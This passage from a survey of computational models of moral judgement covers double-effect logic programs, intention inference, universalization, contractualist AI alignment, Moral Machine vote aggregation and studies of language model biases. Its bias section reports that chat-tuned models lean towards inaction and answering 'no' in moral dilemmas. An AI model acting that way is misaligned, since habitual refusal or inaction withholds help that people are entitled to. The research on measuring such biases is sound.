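The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed a doctrine of triple effect to explain why diverting the trolley might be permissible here. She distinguishes acting *in order that* a harm occurs from acting *because* it will occur. The bystander turns the trolley to get it away from the five. The new track leads back to them, but he goes ahead because the trolley will hit the man and stop before it reaches them.

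Pereira and Saptawijaya represent this with a second counterfactual: if nobody had pushed the man onto the side track, the trolley would not have hit him. In the loop case, this counterfactual is false because the man was already there, so diverting the trolley is permissible under triple effect. They contrast this with a case where the side track is empty and the bystander also pushes a man onto it. The second counterfactual is then true, and the act is impermissible under both doctrines.

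This is a rough substitute for Kamm's distinction. It checks whether the agent put the man on the track, but not why the agent turned the trolley, so someone who turned it to hit the man would pass. Pereira and Saptawijaya want to show that a program can express both doctrines. They don't claim to defend either one or to resolve the dilemmas.

### Three difficulties for the test

Describing the harm slightly differently can reverse the result. In the footbridge program, the harm is that the trolley hits the man. If the harm were instead that the man dies, shoving him would be permissible. His death would count as a side effect, because his body would have stopped the trolley and saved the five even if he had survived the collision. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. The test includes no rule for choosing between the descriptions.

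Harms with more than one cause are also hard to judge this way. Pereira and Saptawijaya consider two allied countries that carry out a terror bombing together. If one of them had killed no civilians, the other's killings would still have ended the war, so testing each country separately would acquit both. Pereira and Saptawijaya instead treat the bombing as one joint action and ask what would have happened if neither country had killed civilians. This is reasonable for allies with a common plan, but it would be hard to justify for two countries that knew nothing of each other's raids.

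The test also covers only part of the doctrine. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2018) sets out a fuller version. The action must not be forbidden in itself, and its good effects must outweigh the bad by some margin. The agent must intend the good effects and none of the bad ones, and must not use the bad effects as a means. If there are bad effects, the agent must also prefer a situation where the action was unnecessary. For example, a bystander might divert a trolley to save an empty parked car, killing a man on the side track. His death is a side effect, so the act passes the counterfactual test, but it violates the doctrine because saving the car does not outweigh his death.

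Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a richer logic that can represent what an agent knows, believes, desires and intends. They need it for the last condition, which they divide into a desire that the situation were different and a belief that the agent would not act this way if it were. It is unclear what would count as such a desire in a self-driving car.

### Inferring intentions from choices

The test takes the agent's goal as given. Suppose the bystander in the switch case hates the man on the side track and throws the switch to kill him. His movement and the outcome are the same as in the original case, but now the rescue is the side effect. People care about this difference. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) give the example of someone whose raised hand hits a woman as she gets up from her chair. Observers may blame him more if he meant to hit her than if he was only eager to answer a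 question.

Earlier models inferred people's beliefs and desires from their behaviour by assuming that they act rationally to get what they want. In *Inference of intention and permissibility in moral decision making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) try to infer intentions as well. An influence diagram shows a decision, its possible outcomes and the value the agent attaches to them, and a counterfactual test identifies which outcomes she intended. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if she would have chosen differently had her action not produced it. In a trolley dilemma, a well-meaning bystander would still throw the switch if the side track were empty, but one who threw it out of hatred for the man on that track would not.

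An observer usually can't see what the bystander would have done, and has to estimate it. The observer learns most about the bystander's motives when people with different motives would have chosen differently. Suppose, for illustration, that one bystander in ten is hostile to the man on the side track and the rest are impartial. With five people on the main track, 95% of impartial bystanders and 99% of hostile ones would divert the trolley. Seeing someone divert it raises the probability that he is hostile only from 10% to 10.4%, since nearly everyone would have done the same. With one person on each track, an impartial bystander has no reason to prefer either and diverts half the time, while a hostile one diverts 95% of the time. Seeing someone divert the trolley then raises the probability that he is hostile from 10% to 17.4%.

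Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report that their model quantitatively explains people's judgements of both intention and permissibility, in new trolley problems as well as the classic ones. Quantitative fit is a more demanding standard than matching a yes or a no, and it is better suited to cases like the loop. Their notion of intention is closer to what moral philosophers mean than the one in Han and colleagues' simulations.

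### What if everybody did that?

Some acts seem wrong even though they cause no harm and the agent intends none. One person who cuts across a new lawn leaves no mark, but people still object, often by asking, "What if everybody did that?" Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) turned this question into a computational model in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*. Their shorter account, *What if everybody did that?*, explains that a person judges whether an act is permissible by working out what would happen if everyone in a similar position acted the same way.

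Suppose 20 people fish in a lake, and a new kind of hook would bring each user 10 extra fish a week. The lake can support five of these hooks, but with six or more, the fish stock collapses and all 20 people lose 50 fish a week. Maria wants to use the new hook, and so far nobody else has one.

If three people want the hook, including Maria, the universalized outcome is three users and 30 extra fish, so she may use it. If 12 people want it, the universalized outcome is a collapse in which the village loses 1,000 fish a week, so she may not. Universalization thus makes the answer depend on how many others want to do the same. Her own hook would add 10 fish and do no damage in either case, so a judge who looked only at the consequences of her act would treat the two cases alike, as would a judge who looked for a rule against hooks and found none.

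The researchers separated this kind of moral reasoning from others by using such threshold problems, including one about fishing hooks, and varying how many people were interested. Adults were more inclined to condemn a fisherman for using the hook when many others wanted it than when few did, although his own use was harmless in both versions. MIT News reported that children as young as four could reason in this way.

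Universalization also gives a different answer from counterfactual thinking in the group project that Pereira and Santos modelled. When three of the other five members already contribute, a member saves 0.08 by staying out. A counterfactual thinker stays out because she imagines changing only her own choice. Someone who universalizes imagines everyone in her position making the same choice, so she contributes, because each member ends up with 4.50 if all six contribute and nothing if nobody does.

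Sydney Levine, the study's lead author, described the mechanism to MIT News as a way to find actions "that are sustainable in my community". Pereira and colleagues say statistical models miss something very similar. A person who universalizes in effect runs a crude simulation of the group in her head, and a record of her verdicts would show its result but not how many people she had in mind.

The question is less hypothetical for a machine than for Maria, because if a manufacturer installs the same rule in every car, all the cars in that position will act the same way. A million cars that reliably swerve to spare careless pedestrians might change how people cross the road, although one driver who does so won't.

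However, universalization can be too restrictive. When 12 people want to use the hook, it forbids all of them from doing so, although the lake could support five. The villagers would do better to agree on five licences and share the extra fish.

### What the affected people would agree to

Contractualism is a family of moral theories on which people who want different things can settle what to do by asking what they would all accept under fair conditions. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as a basis for designing AI systems. In the paper, a contract is an agreement that leaves everyone better off than if they had refused, and that involves no deception, manipulation or coercion.

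Economists can calculate what ideal bargainers would accept in simple cases. In John Nash's well-known account, they choose the arrangement that maximises the product of everyone's gains. Levine and colleagues use a story, adapted from experiments on people, in which a stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property while the neighbour is away. Suppose the stranger offers $1 million for sticking plastic forks in the lawn, a nuisance the neighbour would value at $100. If the men can share the money and their gains are measured in money, the product is largest when each gains $499,950. The neighbour would surely agree, so Hank may break the usual rule about other people's property. If the stranger offers $20 for breaking all the windows, no division of the money leaves both men better off, so the usual rule still applies.

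"Virtual bargaining" means imagining this negotiation instead of holding it. It supports breaking the rule only if the imagined bargain gives the neighbour a share of the money. If Hank keeps the whole million, the neighbour is left with forks in his lawn and no compensation. Even if Hank pays, the neighbour has not actually consented, and some people would say Hank still owes him an apology.

The trolley problem is harder for this approach. Diverting the trolley would kill the man on the side track, so no agreement to divert it benefits all six people. A bargain struck at that moment would therefore rule out throwing the switch, even though most people find throwing it acceptable. If the six had bargained beforehand, when each was equally likely to end up in any of the six positions, they would all agree to divert the trolley, because that would lower everyone's risk of death from five in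 six to one in six. They would agree to the footbridge shove for the same reason. Neither kind of bargaining separates the two cases as most people do, whereas the doctrine of double effect does. For cars, bargaining beforehand may still be the more sensible model, because most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians.

### Cheaper substitutes for an agreement

Nobody can hold a negotiation, or even imagine one in detail, each time a decision comes up. The "resource-rational" part of the proposal is that people get by with approximations, and spend more effort only when it is worth it. Levine and colleagues arrange the approximations by how the agreement comes about and what it covers:

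| What the agreement covers | People really negotiate | Someone imagines the negotiation | Someone reuses an earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular case | A citizens' assembly discusses it | Virtual bargaining | Follow a precedent |
| How much weight each person's welfare gets | A public health body sets priorities | Ask how much one's act implies that others matter | Apply weights already agreed |
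| A rule for many cases | A legislature passes a law | Universalization | Follow the rule |

Effort and accuracy generally fall from the top left to the bottom right. Universalization appears here as a simplified bargain in which everyone has to follow the same policy. Levine and colleagues count the usual methods of tuning language models on human judgements as the use of precedents, because the system is given cases paired with verdicts and tries to give the most closely analogous verdict in a new case. In this scheme, a statistical model is one of nine shortcuts rather than a rival to psychology, and it is suitable for a new case if that case resembles the old ones.

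The links between the shortcuts are the most attractive part of the proposal. Levine and colleagues imagine a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. On New Year's Eve, someone invites all the affected neighbours to a party, and they all agree to a late night. A system that had only the rule would enforce it, but one that treated the rule as a simpler substitute for the neighbours' agreement could make an exception, because the neighbours have agreed to the noise.

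The system still has to choose which shortcut to use. Formally, it should pick the method *m* with the highest expected value of

Δ*u*₁ × Δ*u*₂ × … × Δ*u*ₙ − *C*(*m*)

where each Δ*u* is what one of the *n* affected people gains from the arrangement that the method produces, and *C*(*m*) is the cost of using the method. Suppose two people are affected, following a rule costs 1 and simulating a bargain costs 10. In a routine case the rule gives each person a gain of 6, while a bargain would find gains of 6 and 7. The rule scores 36 − 1 = 35 and the bargain 42 − 10 = 32, so the system follows the rule. In an unusual case the rule might block a deal worth 20 to each person, and the bargain would then win by 390 to −1.

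The formula is flawed because its result can depend on the units used to measure people's gains. In the example, if someone measures the first person's gains in units a tenth of the size, the routine products become 360 and 420, and the bargain wins by 410 to 359, although nothing about the people has changed. Nash's original solution doesn't have this problem, because a change of units multiplies every arrangement's product by the same amount and so preserves their order. The problem arises because the formula subtracts a cost from the product. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to make the idea precise, so this is a fault in the formula rather than in the general proposal. A more basic difficulty is that the system must estimate how good a bargain would be before simulating it. When Levine and colleagues tried the idea on language models, they simply told the models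 to bargain if a case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate.

### Who supplies the inputs

The models differ in how much they need to know before they can start:

| Model | What someone must supply | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Double-effect test | What the act causes, the agent's goal, and which effect is wrong | Permissible or impermissible |
| Intention inference | The options, their outcomes, the choice, and how people with different values would choose | A graded judgement of intention and permissibility |
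| Universalization | How many people would want to do the same, and what would happen if they did | A judgement of how acceptable the act is |
| Resource-rational contractualism | Who is affected, what each would gain or lose, and what each method costs | A method, and the decision it leads to |

The models also differ in purpose. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, and Levine and colleagues in their 2020 study, set out to explain human judgement. In their first paper, Pereira and Saptawijaya aim for a general toolkit that would let programmers encode whatever moral rules they chose, and they suggest using it to teach morality to children and in machines that work in health care. Only the contractualist proposal includes a recommendation for how AI systems in general should make decisions.

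A common objection to such models is that researchers have to build them by hand for a few cases. In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) raise this objection to Pereira and Saptawijaya's work. They say that the programmer specifies what each action leads to, so the system doesn't infer it, and that every new case needs a new program. They add that this is redundant and can lead to inconsistencies. The six trolley cases support the objection, since the interesting part of each was in the rules, which a person had to write before the test.

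Dyoub and colleagues propose that the machine learn its rules from examples. They describe a customer-service chatbot whose trainer enters possible answers and marks the unethical ones. The first answer marked unethical claims that a product is a healthy way to lose weight, and from it the system concludes that every answer is unethical. After an acceptable answer, it narrows the rule to answers that lack supporting evidence, and after later examples it adds a rule against spreading false beliefs. People can read and correct such rules, and the method can work with few examples. But the trial was small and preliminary, and a system that learns from a trainer's verdicts will also learn the trainer's mistakes, an objection that also applies to the statistical models.

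Levine and colleagues suggest that a language model could translate a description in ordinary words into the symbols that a formal model needs. A separate program would then carry out the universalization or the bargaining. They cite early work that uses language models to extract the relevant features automatically, but the complete system is still a proposal. If it worked, a programmer would no longer have to encode every case for the double-effect test.

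It would also leave the contested decisions to the language model, such as whether the harm is that the trolley hits the man or that he dies, who counts as being in Maria's position, and how much the neighbour minds the forks. The model's answers would probably follow those most common in its training text, so common opinion would re-enter through the inputs.

Errors would also matter more than in the voting system, where a small error in a weight changes the outcome only when the options are already close. The loop case and the man-in-front case differ only in whether a heavy object stands behind the man, so a language model that overlooked the object would cause a permissible act to be judged impermissible. A person checking the translated rules could see that the object was missing, but there is no time to check when a car's brakes have failed.

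## Do statistical models copy human errors?

Pereira and colleagues warn that a model fitted to common judgements may perpetuate common mistakes. Supporters of aggregation reply that individual mistakes cancel out. Both can point to real cases, because the word "error" covers at least four different things in this dispute:

| Kind of error | Example | Effect of adding more voters |
|---|---|---|
| Random inconsistency | A woman gives a kidney to the younger patient on Monday and to the older one on Friday, for no reason | It mostly cancels out |
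| Distortion by the question | A survey makes people choose between saving men and saving women, so nobody can say that gender shouldn't matter | It stays |
| Systematic bias | Most people go easier on a harm that comes from doing nothing | It stays |
| An outvoted minority | 30% of voters want cars to protect passengers, and the cars never do | It stays, and its size depends on how the votes are combined |

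A critic who says that a model gets a case wrong may mean that it ignored a minority view that deserved some influence. Outvoting a minority isn't strictly an error, since it can happen without anyone misjudging anything, but collecting more data wouldn't resolve the objection.

### What a majority can correct

Suppose a case has a right answer and 101 people judge it independently, each with probability *p* of being right. The chance that most of them are right is the sum, for every *k* from 51 to 101, of

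C(101, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(101 − *k*)

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 101. If *p* is 0.6, the majority is right about 98% of the time, although each person is only a little better than a coin toss. If *p* is 0.4, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Aggregation therefore magnifies whatever tendency people already have, good or bad.

An average accuracy above one half is not enough to make the majority reliable. Suppose people are right 70% of the time in four cases out of five, but a shared bias reduces this to 20% in the fifth. Their average accuracy is still 60%. The majority will be right in nearly all of the first group and wrong in nearly all of the rest, so it will be right about 80% of the time instead of 98%. Adding voters won't raise that figure, because it only makes the majority more likely to be wrong in the cases where people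 share the bias.

The same thing happens when a model averages weights instead of counting votes, as the voting system for self-driving cars does. Averaging over 1.3 million voters almost removes their individual errors. But if a shared bias makes everyone's weight for, say, a child's life too high by 0.2, the average will be too high by about 0.2 however many people vote.

This arithmetic can't show whether people judge dilemmas correctly more or less than half the time, and it depends on someone being able to say what the right answers are. It does show that a dataset's size is a poor guide to its quality, which depends on how much of the error people share.

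### People who change their answers

Some human error is random. In one experiment, participants decided which of two patients should get a kidney when only one was available, and answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers changed only the order of presentation, but participants still sometimes reversed their decisions in controversial cases.

Suppose 70% of a population hold the settled view that the younger patient should get the kidney, and everyone answers against their settled view 15% of the time. In a survey, 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 64% of answers will favour the younger patient. The inconsistency makes the majority look smaller but doesn't reverse it.

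Inconsistent answers can reverse the majority in a survey if one side is less sure of its view than the other. Suppose 60% of people favour the younger patient but answer against their own view 30% of the time, while the other 40% favour the older patient and answer against their view only 5% of the time. Then 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 44% of answers will favour the younger patient, and the survey will show a majority for the older one. Adding more respondents wouldn't correct this, but asking each person nine times and counting their most frequent answer would raise the figure to about 54%. In the Moral Machine, each voter judged only a few accidents, all different, so nobody could check how settled their views were.

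Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, point out that people's moral preferences often develop over time. They argue that a system should follow legitimate changes in people's moral reasoning but ignore changes caused by inattention, cognitive biases or other arbitrary factors. These changes can be impossible to tell apart from the answers alone. If a woman switches to favouring the older patient after nursing her father, and a man does so because he is tired, their recorded answers will look the same. A model that averages all their answers would discount her new view as error, while one that uses only the latest answers would count his lapse as his real view.

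### How the question shapes the answer

The Moral Machine made visitors choose who would die. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much that mattered. They recruited 2,352 people, in samples that roughly matched the populations of the United States and Britain, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group faced forced choices, such as whether self-driving cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

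In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women, while 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment. Both results can be true of the same population, because someone who thinks gender shouldn't matter may follow a slight preference or habit when forced to choose. The forced-choice answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results, so the new sample was not unusual. The Moral Machine had not given participants the option of equal treatment.

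The equal-treatment option may have sounded nicer because it didn't mention killing, so Bigman and Gray ran a second study with 843 Americans, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to spare people who were obeying the law. In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road, and 89.9% chose the one that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives at stake, over one that also considered age, gender and status.

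They also ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made visitors choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people wanted self-driving cars to act on it. A forced choice is a poor basis for a rule because it can measure people's preferences without measuring whether they think those preferences should count.

In a reply published with Bigman and Gray's comment, Awad and colleagues concede that visitors could not directly state a preference for equality. They add that anyone who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it when choosing, since the accidents also differed in other ways. If millions had done this, the effect of age would have been close to zero instead of among the largest. This is a fair point about age, but it assumes that people can see a feature without being influenced by it.

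They also object to the wording. One could describe the equal-treatment option just as accurately by saying that the car "should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. The second study used wording between these two, and support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. So Bigman and Gray's percentages also depend on the phrasing, although clear majorities still favored ignoring gender, fitness and status.

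The reply's best evidence comes from an unpublished part of the Moral Machine. After their 13 decisions, visitors could open a page with nine sliders and set how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning that it shouldn't. More than 99% of those who saw the page moved at least one slider, giving 585,531 sets of answers. On the sliders, most visitors still strongly preferred people to pets, more lives to fewer, the young to the old and law-abiding pedestrians to others. The most common setting for gender and fitness was equality, and visitors' choices had shown only weak preferences on both. Social status was the one clear discrepancy. Visitors had favoured high-status characters in the accidents but set the slider to equality, and Awad and colleagues accept that visitors would probably be unhappy if a car acted on those choices.

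However, each slider started near the position suggested by the visitor's earlier choices rather than at the midpoint, and this may have drawn answers towards those choices. Awad and colleagues therefore also analysed each slider using only the visitors who had moved it. They found the same pattern, though these visitors were still volunteers who had just spent several minutes deciding who should die in hypothetical dilemmas.

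The two methods agree more than the exchange suggests. Both indicate that people don't want cars to consider gender, fitness or social status, so a model fitted to votes on the accidents would contain weights that most of the voters would reject. The methods disagree about age: about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted children and elderly people treated equally, while most slider users did not. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may have one stable set of preferences that the two methods measure differently, or preferences that are fragmented, inconsistent and not yet settled. If they are unsettled, there is no public view on age for a statistical model to recover, and the survey's designer would in effect be choosing the answer.

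### Minorities that lose every time

Even if everyone answers consistently and the question is fair, a minority can have disproportionately little influence. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine what happens when a designer averages people's weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues do. The paper's model has only two groups, and everyone within a group has the same preferences.

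For example, suppose 70% of voters care only about how many people die, and 30% care only about whether the victims were obeying the law. If each voter gives a weight of 1 to the factor they care about, the average weights are 0.7 for deaths and 0.3 for lawfulness. When the groups disagree, the car follows the minority's preference only if the difference in lawfulness between the two outcomes is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times the difference in deaths. If all combinations of differences are equally common, the minority prevails in about 26% of disagreements.

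The shortfall grows as the groups' values diverge. Feffer and colleagues represent each group's weights as an arrow of length 1, and the angle between the arrows determines how often the groups disagree. Their formulas give these results for a minority of 30%:

| Angle between the groups' values | Cases in which they disagree | Disputes that the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
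| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

So the minority gets least when it has most to complain about. If the two groups wanted exactly opposite things, it would never win.

People who know how the system works can also exaggerate their preferences. In the example, the majority could claim to put a weight of about 0.90 on deaths and −0.43 on obeying the law, as though it preferred to kill law-abiding people. Multiplying −0.43 by the majority's share of 0.7 gives about −0.3, which cancels the minority's contribution, so the car considers only the number of deaths. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always do something like this. If the groups reach a point where neither could gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. If they are close in size and nearly opposed, there may be no such point, because each group can keep improving on its last exaggeration.

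Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate, since nobody had told them that their answers would determine how a car behaves. A government that consulted the public properly would have to tell people this, which would give them a reason to exaggerate.

The result depends on every arrow having the same length. In the voting system for cars, voters who answer more consistently have longer arrows and more influence, which is how Cara prevailed over Ann and Ben in the earlier example. A minority that answers consistently could therefore win more than its share. Averaging doesn't always favour the majority, but it makes people's influence depend on things with no obvious bearing on how much influence they should have.

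Other methods have drawbacks too. A designer could take the median of each weight instead of the average, which would remove an individual's incentive to exaggerate. But in the two-group model, the median is the majority's weight, so the minority would lose every dispute even if everyone was honest. The designer could also pick one voter at random and follow that person's preferences. The minority would then win 30% of disputes on average, and nobody would gain by lying, because anyone's stated preferences might be the ones that count. Feffer and colleagues note the usual objection that this leaves too much to chance and ignores every other voter. They suggest that people with conflicting values may also need to discuss them.

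### Systematic bias in language models

People tend to judge harm from an action more severely than equal harm from doing nothing. Psychologists call this omission bias. Because many people share it, combining their judgments won't remove it, and a language model trained on what people write might copy it.

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that language models can exaggerate human biases. It compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people in a series of studies, which Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In the first study, the four models and 285 Americans from a representative sample considered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine problems in which a person's own interest conflicted with the group's, such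 as whether to save water during a drought. In the dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. In the other problems, they were more altruistic than people.

On such a test, a model that usually says "no" will seem to favour inaction whenever the question is "Should I act?" The researchers therefore reworded the dilemmas for a second study with 474 new participants. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on it instead of helping, so answering "no" to both is contradictory.

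With both versions, a researcher can measure the two biases separately. Suppose a model says "no" to leaving 80% of the time and "no" to staying 60% of the time. It says "no" in 70% of its answers overall, which is a bias towards that word. It chooses to help in 20% of its answers to the first version and 60% of its answers to the second, an average of 40%, so it also leans towards inaction. (These figures are invented.)

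The models showed both biases, while people's answers changed little with the wording. Cheung and colleagues report that GPT-4o, unlike the other models, did not tend to say "no". A third study used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models again showed both biases and the human participants showed neither, so in those cases, at least, the models were not copying the people they were compared with.

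The final study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. One was trained only to predict text, another was trained further to behave as a chatbot, and the third, Centaur, was trained further on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong biases. Dolan quotes Maier's explanation that these came from efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour. A rater who sees one answer at a time may well prefer the cautious one every time, and cannot notice that the answers contradict each other.

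This counts against the simplest version of the charge that statistical models copy human errors. Neither the version trained only on human text nor the one trained on experimental data showed the biases. They appeared when a company fitted the model to people's opinions of its answers rather than to people's decisions. The voting system for cars uses decisions, so it may be safer in this respect than a chatbot. But the comparison involved only one family of models, and other companies train theirs differently. Centaur's good result also doesn't make it a substitute for people, since Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, caution against replacing human participants with language models.

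Language models seem to copy and enlarge at least one human bias. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and other models judge character from faces, as people do. For judgements of competence, the effect was larger in the models than in people. It remained large when the models used a nine-point scale, so having to choose between two faces was not the whole cause.

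Other biases vary between models. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine models and found significant biases about protected attributes in every model. The favoured groups depended on the model and the dilemma, and open-source models had stronger preferences for marginalised groups. One would not expect such differences if every model copied the same human bias.

### Answers that depend on labels

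A language model's choices can also depend on details unrelated to the people in the dilemma, such as how the options are labelled. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated part of Takemoto's comparison between language models and the Moral Machine's visitors. They used the same accidents but changed the outcome labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". A small version of Llama 2 then almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

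A model that nearly always chooses "(B)" can appear to have moral preferences because of how Takemoto's program generated the accidents. In about 75% of the accidents that compared group sizes, choosing "Case 1" meant saving the larger group. The same choice also usually meant saving pets instead of people, and old people instead of young ones. A model that chose "Case 1" because of its label could therefore seem to favor saving more lives, or saving the elderly.

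Oh and Demberg corrected the imbalance and repeated the test with more models. One version of OLMo chose "Case 2" in 99% of accidents. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a large version of Llama 3.1 had more consistent preferences, but these differed in many respects from Takemoto's results. This makes his finding that some models came close to human preferences less secure.

The researchers then gave four open models 16 versions of each accident, varying details that should make no moral difference, such as the order of the outcomes or the punctuation. The large Llama 3.1 model gave the same answer to all 16 versions for only 12.6% of accidents. The smaller Llama 3 did so for 1.3%, and the small Llama 2 for none.

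The large model was not unreliable about everything. For accidents that differed in only one respect, Oh and Demberg compared its answers to three versions of the question and counted how often they failed to match:

| What differed | Answers that did not all match |
|---|---|
| People or pets | 16% |
| Number of lives | 22% |
| Social status | 45% |
| Age | 59% |
| Fitness | 59% |
| Gender | 70% |

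Three coin tosses would not all match 75% of the time, so the model's answers about gender were close to guesses. It was most reliable about people and pets and about the number of lives, where the Moral Machine's visitors also had their strongest preferences. The models had difficulty with trade-offs, but they did well on questions that posed no dilemma, such as whether to kill people or spare them, which suggests that they could follow the instructions.

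A tendency to prefer one label isn't a moral bias, and researchers can remove it from an experiment by showing each accident twice, with the labels swapped. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, similarly attributes the habit of answering "no" to how the question is put rather than to a change in moral judgement. This is reassuring about what the models have learned, but a user who asks only once still gets whichever answer the wording favours.

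Cheung and colleagues, like Oh and Demberg, tested only models from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be more consistent. Both tests are easy to repeat, and a developer who wants to sell a model for moral advice could run them and publish the results.

### Whether psychological models avoid the problem

A model based on human psychology can copy human errors. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, for instance, judge their model of intention by how well it explains people's verdicts. If those verdicts contain a bias, a model that omitted it would fit worse. The better-fitting model would therefore include the bias, and a machine that acted on that model would repeat people's mistakes.

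The simulations of cooperation don't use people's verdicts, so they can't copy errors from them, but they can copy faults in the capacities they represent. Counterfactual thinking is a likely source of such faults, because nobody observes what would have happened. The woman who missed her train because of traffic may tell herself that she should have known to cycle, although nothing that morning suggested a traffic jam. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. Motives may also distort counterfactual thinking. Somebody who refused to join a group project that failed may want to believe that it would have failed anyway.

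Pereira and Santos's counterfactual thinkers make random errors, which help cooperation survive, but they have no such bias. In the main example, where three contributors out of six are needed, an agent never gains more than about 0.36 on average by contributing, however many others do. If every agent underrated this gain by 0.4, perhaps because that excuses those who keep their money, contributing would always look like a loss. With *β* at 5 and no random exploration, the formulas imply that the population would then spend about 95% of its time without a single contributor. Without the bias, it spends most of its time with about 34 contributors out of 50.

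A shared bias in the opposite direction would make cooperation more common, so copying a human fault isn't always harmful. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) similarly argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that a bias can be a useful adaptation in one context and a mistake in another, and that removing it doesn't make a system neutral. Neither a car that never swerves because of omission bias nor one that always swerves to save more people is neutral, so whoever corrects the bias has to decide what the car should do instead.

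Psychological models make it easier to find a fault. A researcher can write a bias into the model as a separate term, then set that term to zero and see what changes. A statistical modeller can sometimes exclude a bias too. The 23 features in the voting system for cars don't include whether the car swerves, so the system has no weight for a preference for inaction. The Moral Machine's random design should also stop that preference from distorting the other weights much. But these methods only work for a bias that somebody has thought of and can separate from the rest of the judgement. If a shared tendency to value the elderly less is a mistake, it would be part of the weight for age, and nothing in the record would distinguish it from a considered view.

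### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could estimate how much error people share without first deciding which moral theory is true. They would need to ask a representative sample of people to judge the same set of dilemmas several times over some weeks. Reversals between sessions would measure inconsistency. They could also randomly vary the wording, and whether people could ask for equal treatment, to measure how much the way a question is asked affects the answers.

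Measuring shared bias is harder. Researchers could give some participants more information and time to discuss the cases, then see how their judgements change. If as many people move towards swerving as away from it, their earlier errors probably cancelled out, and a model fitted to their quick judgements would do nearly as well as one fitted to their considered ones. If nine in ten of those who change move the same way, they probably shared a bias, which a model fitted to their quick judgements would have copied. Discussion can also produce conformity, so researchers would need many separate groups to check that a few persuasive speakers did not cause the change. This method would also miss any prejudice that people still share after discussion.

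Comparing a language model's bias at each stage of training with the human bias on the same questions would show whether the model copied an error, enlarged it or acquired it from its developer. Cheung and colleagues have made this comparison for one family of models and two biases.

Researchers could test whether a model also perpetuates the mistakes it copies by letting some people take advice from a biased model for several months, then comparing their unaided judgements with those of people who had not used it. Maier told Dolan that his team had not studied how users react to the models' advice, and that it is still unknown how much the advice sways their judgement in practice.

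## Does adding psychology give better predictions or better conduct?

A model of how people think may copy some of their errors and still be useful if it predicts their judgements more accurately than a purely statistical model does, or if a machine that uses it behaves better. Researchers have tested prediction mostly on Moral Machine and kidney data, and conduct on language models that have to share a resource.

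### Weights on abstract concepts

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, built a model that combines the statistical and psychological approaches. Like the voting system for cars, it learns a set of weights for each Moral Machine visitor. But two parts of its design come from a psychological theory that people learn morality by picking up abstract principles from those around them.

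The model assigns weights to 18 abstract concepts, such as "old", "female" and "doctor", instead of to the 20 characters. A visitor's decision about an elderly woman therefore changes the model's prediction of how that visitor would treat an elderly man. One of the concepts is whether the car swerves, so the model, unlike the voting system, can represent a preference for inaction.

The model also assumes that visitors' weights are normally distributed around the norm of their group, such as a country. This makes it a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates individuals and their group together and uses each estimate to improve the other. Suppose Danes on average give youth a weight of 1, with a variance of 0.25 between individuals. One Dane's eight answers alone suggest a weight of 0, with a variance of 1 because there are so few. If each estimate counts in inverse proportion to its variance,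 the group norm gets four fifths of the influence, and the combined estimate is 0.8. If she answers many more dilemmas and her answers still suggest a weight of 0, but with a variance of only 0.05, the combined estimate drops to about 0.17.

The model also learns which weights are correlated across people. People who value infants highly probably also value pregnant women highly, so a person's answer about one is evidence of how they value the other.

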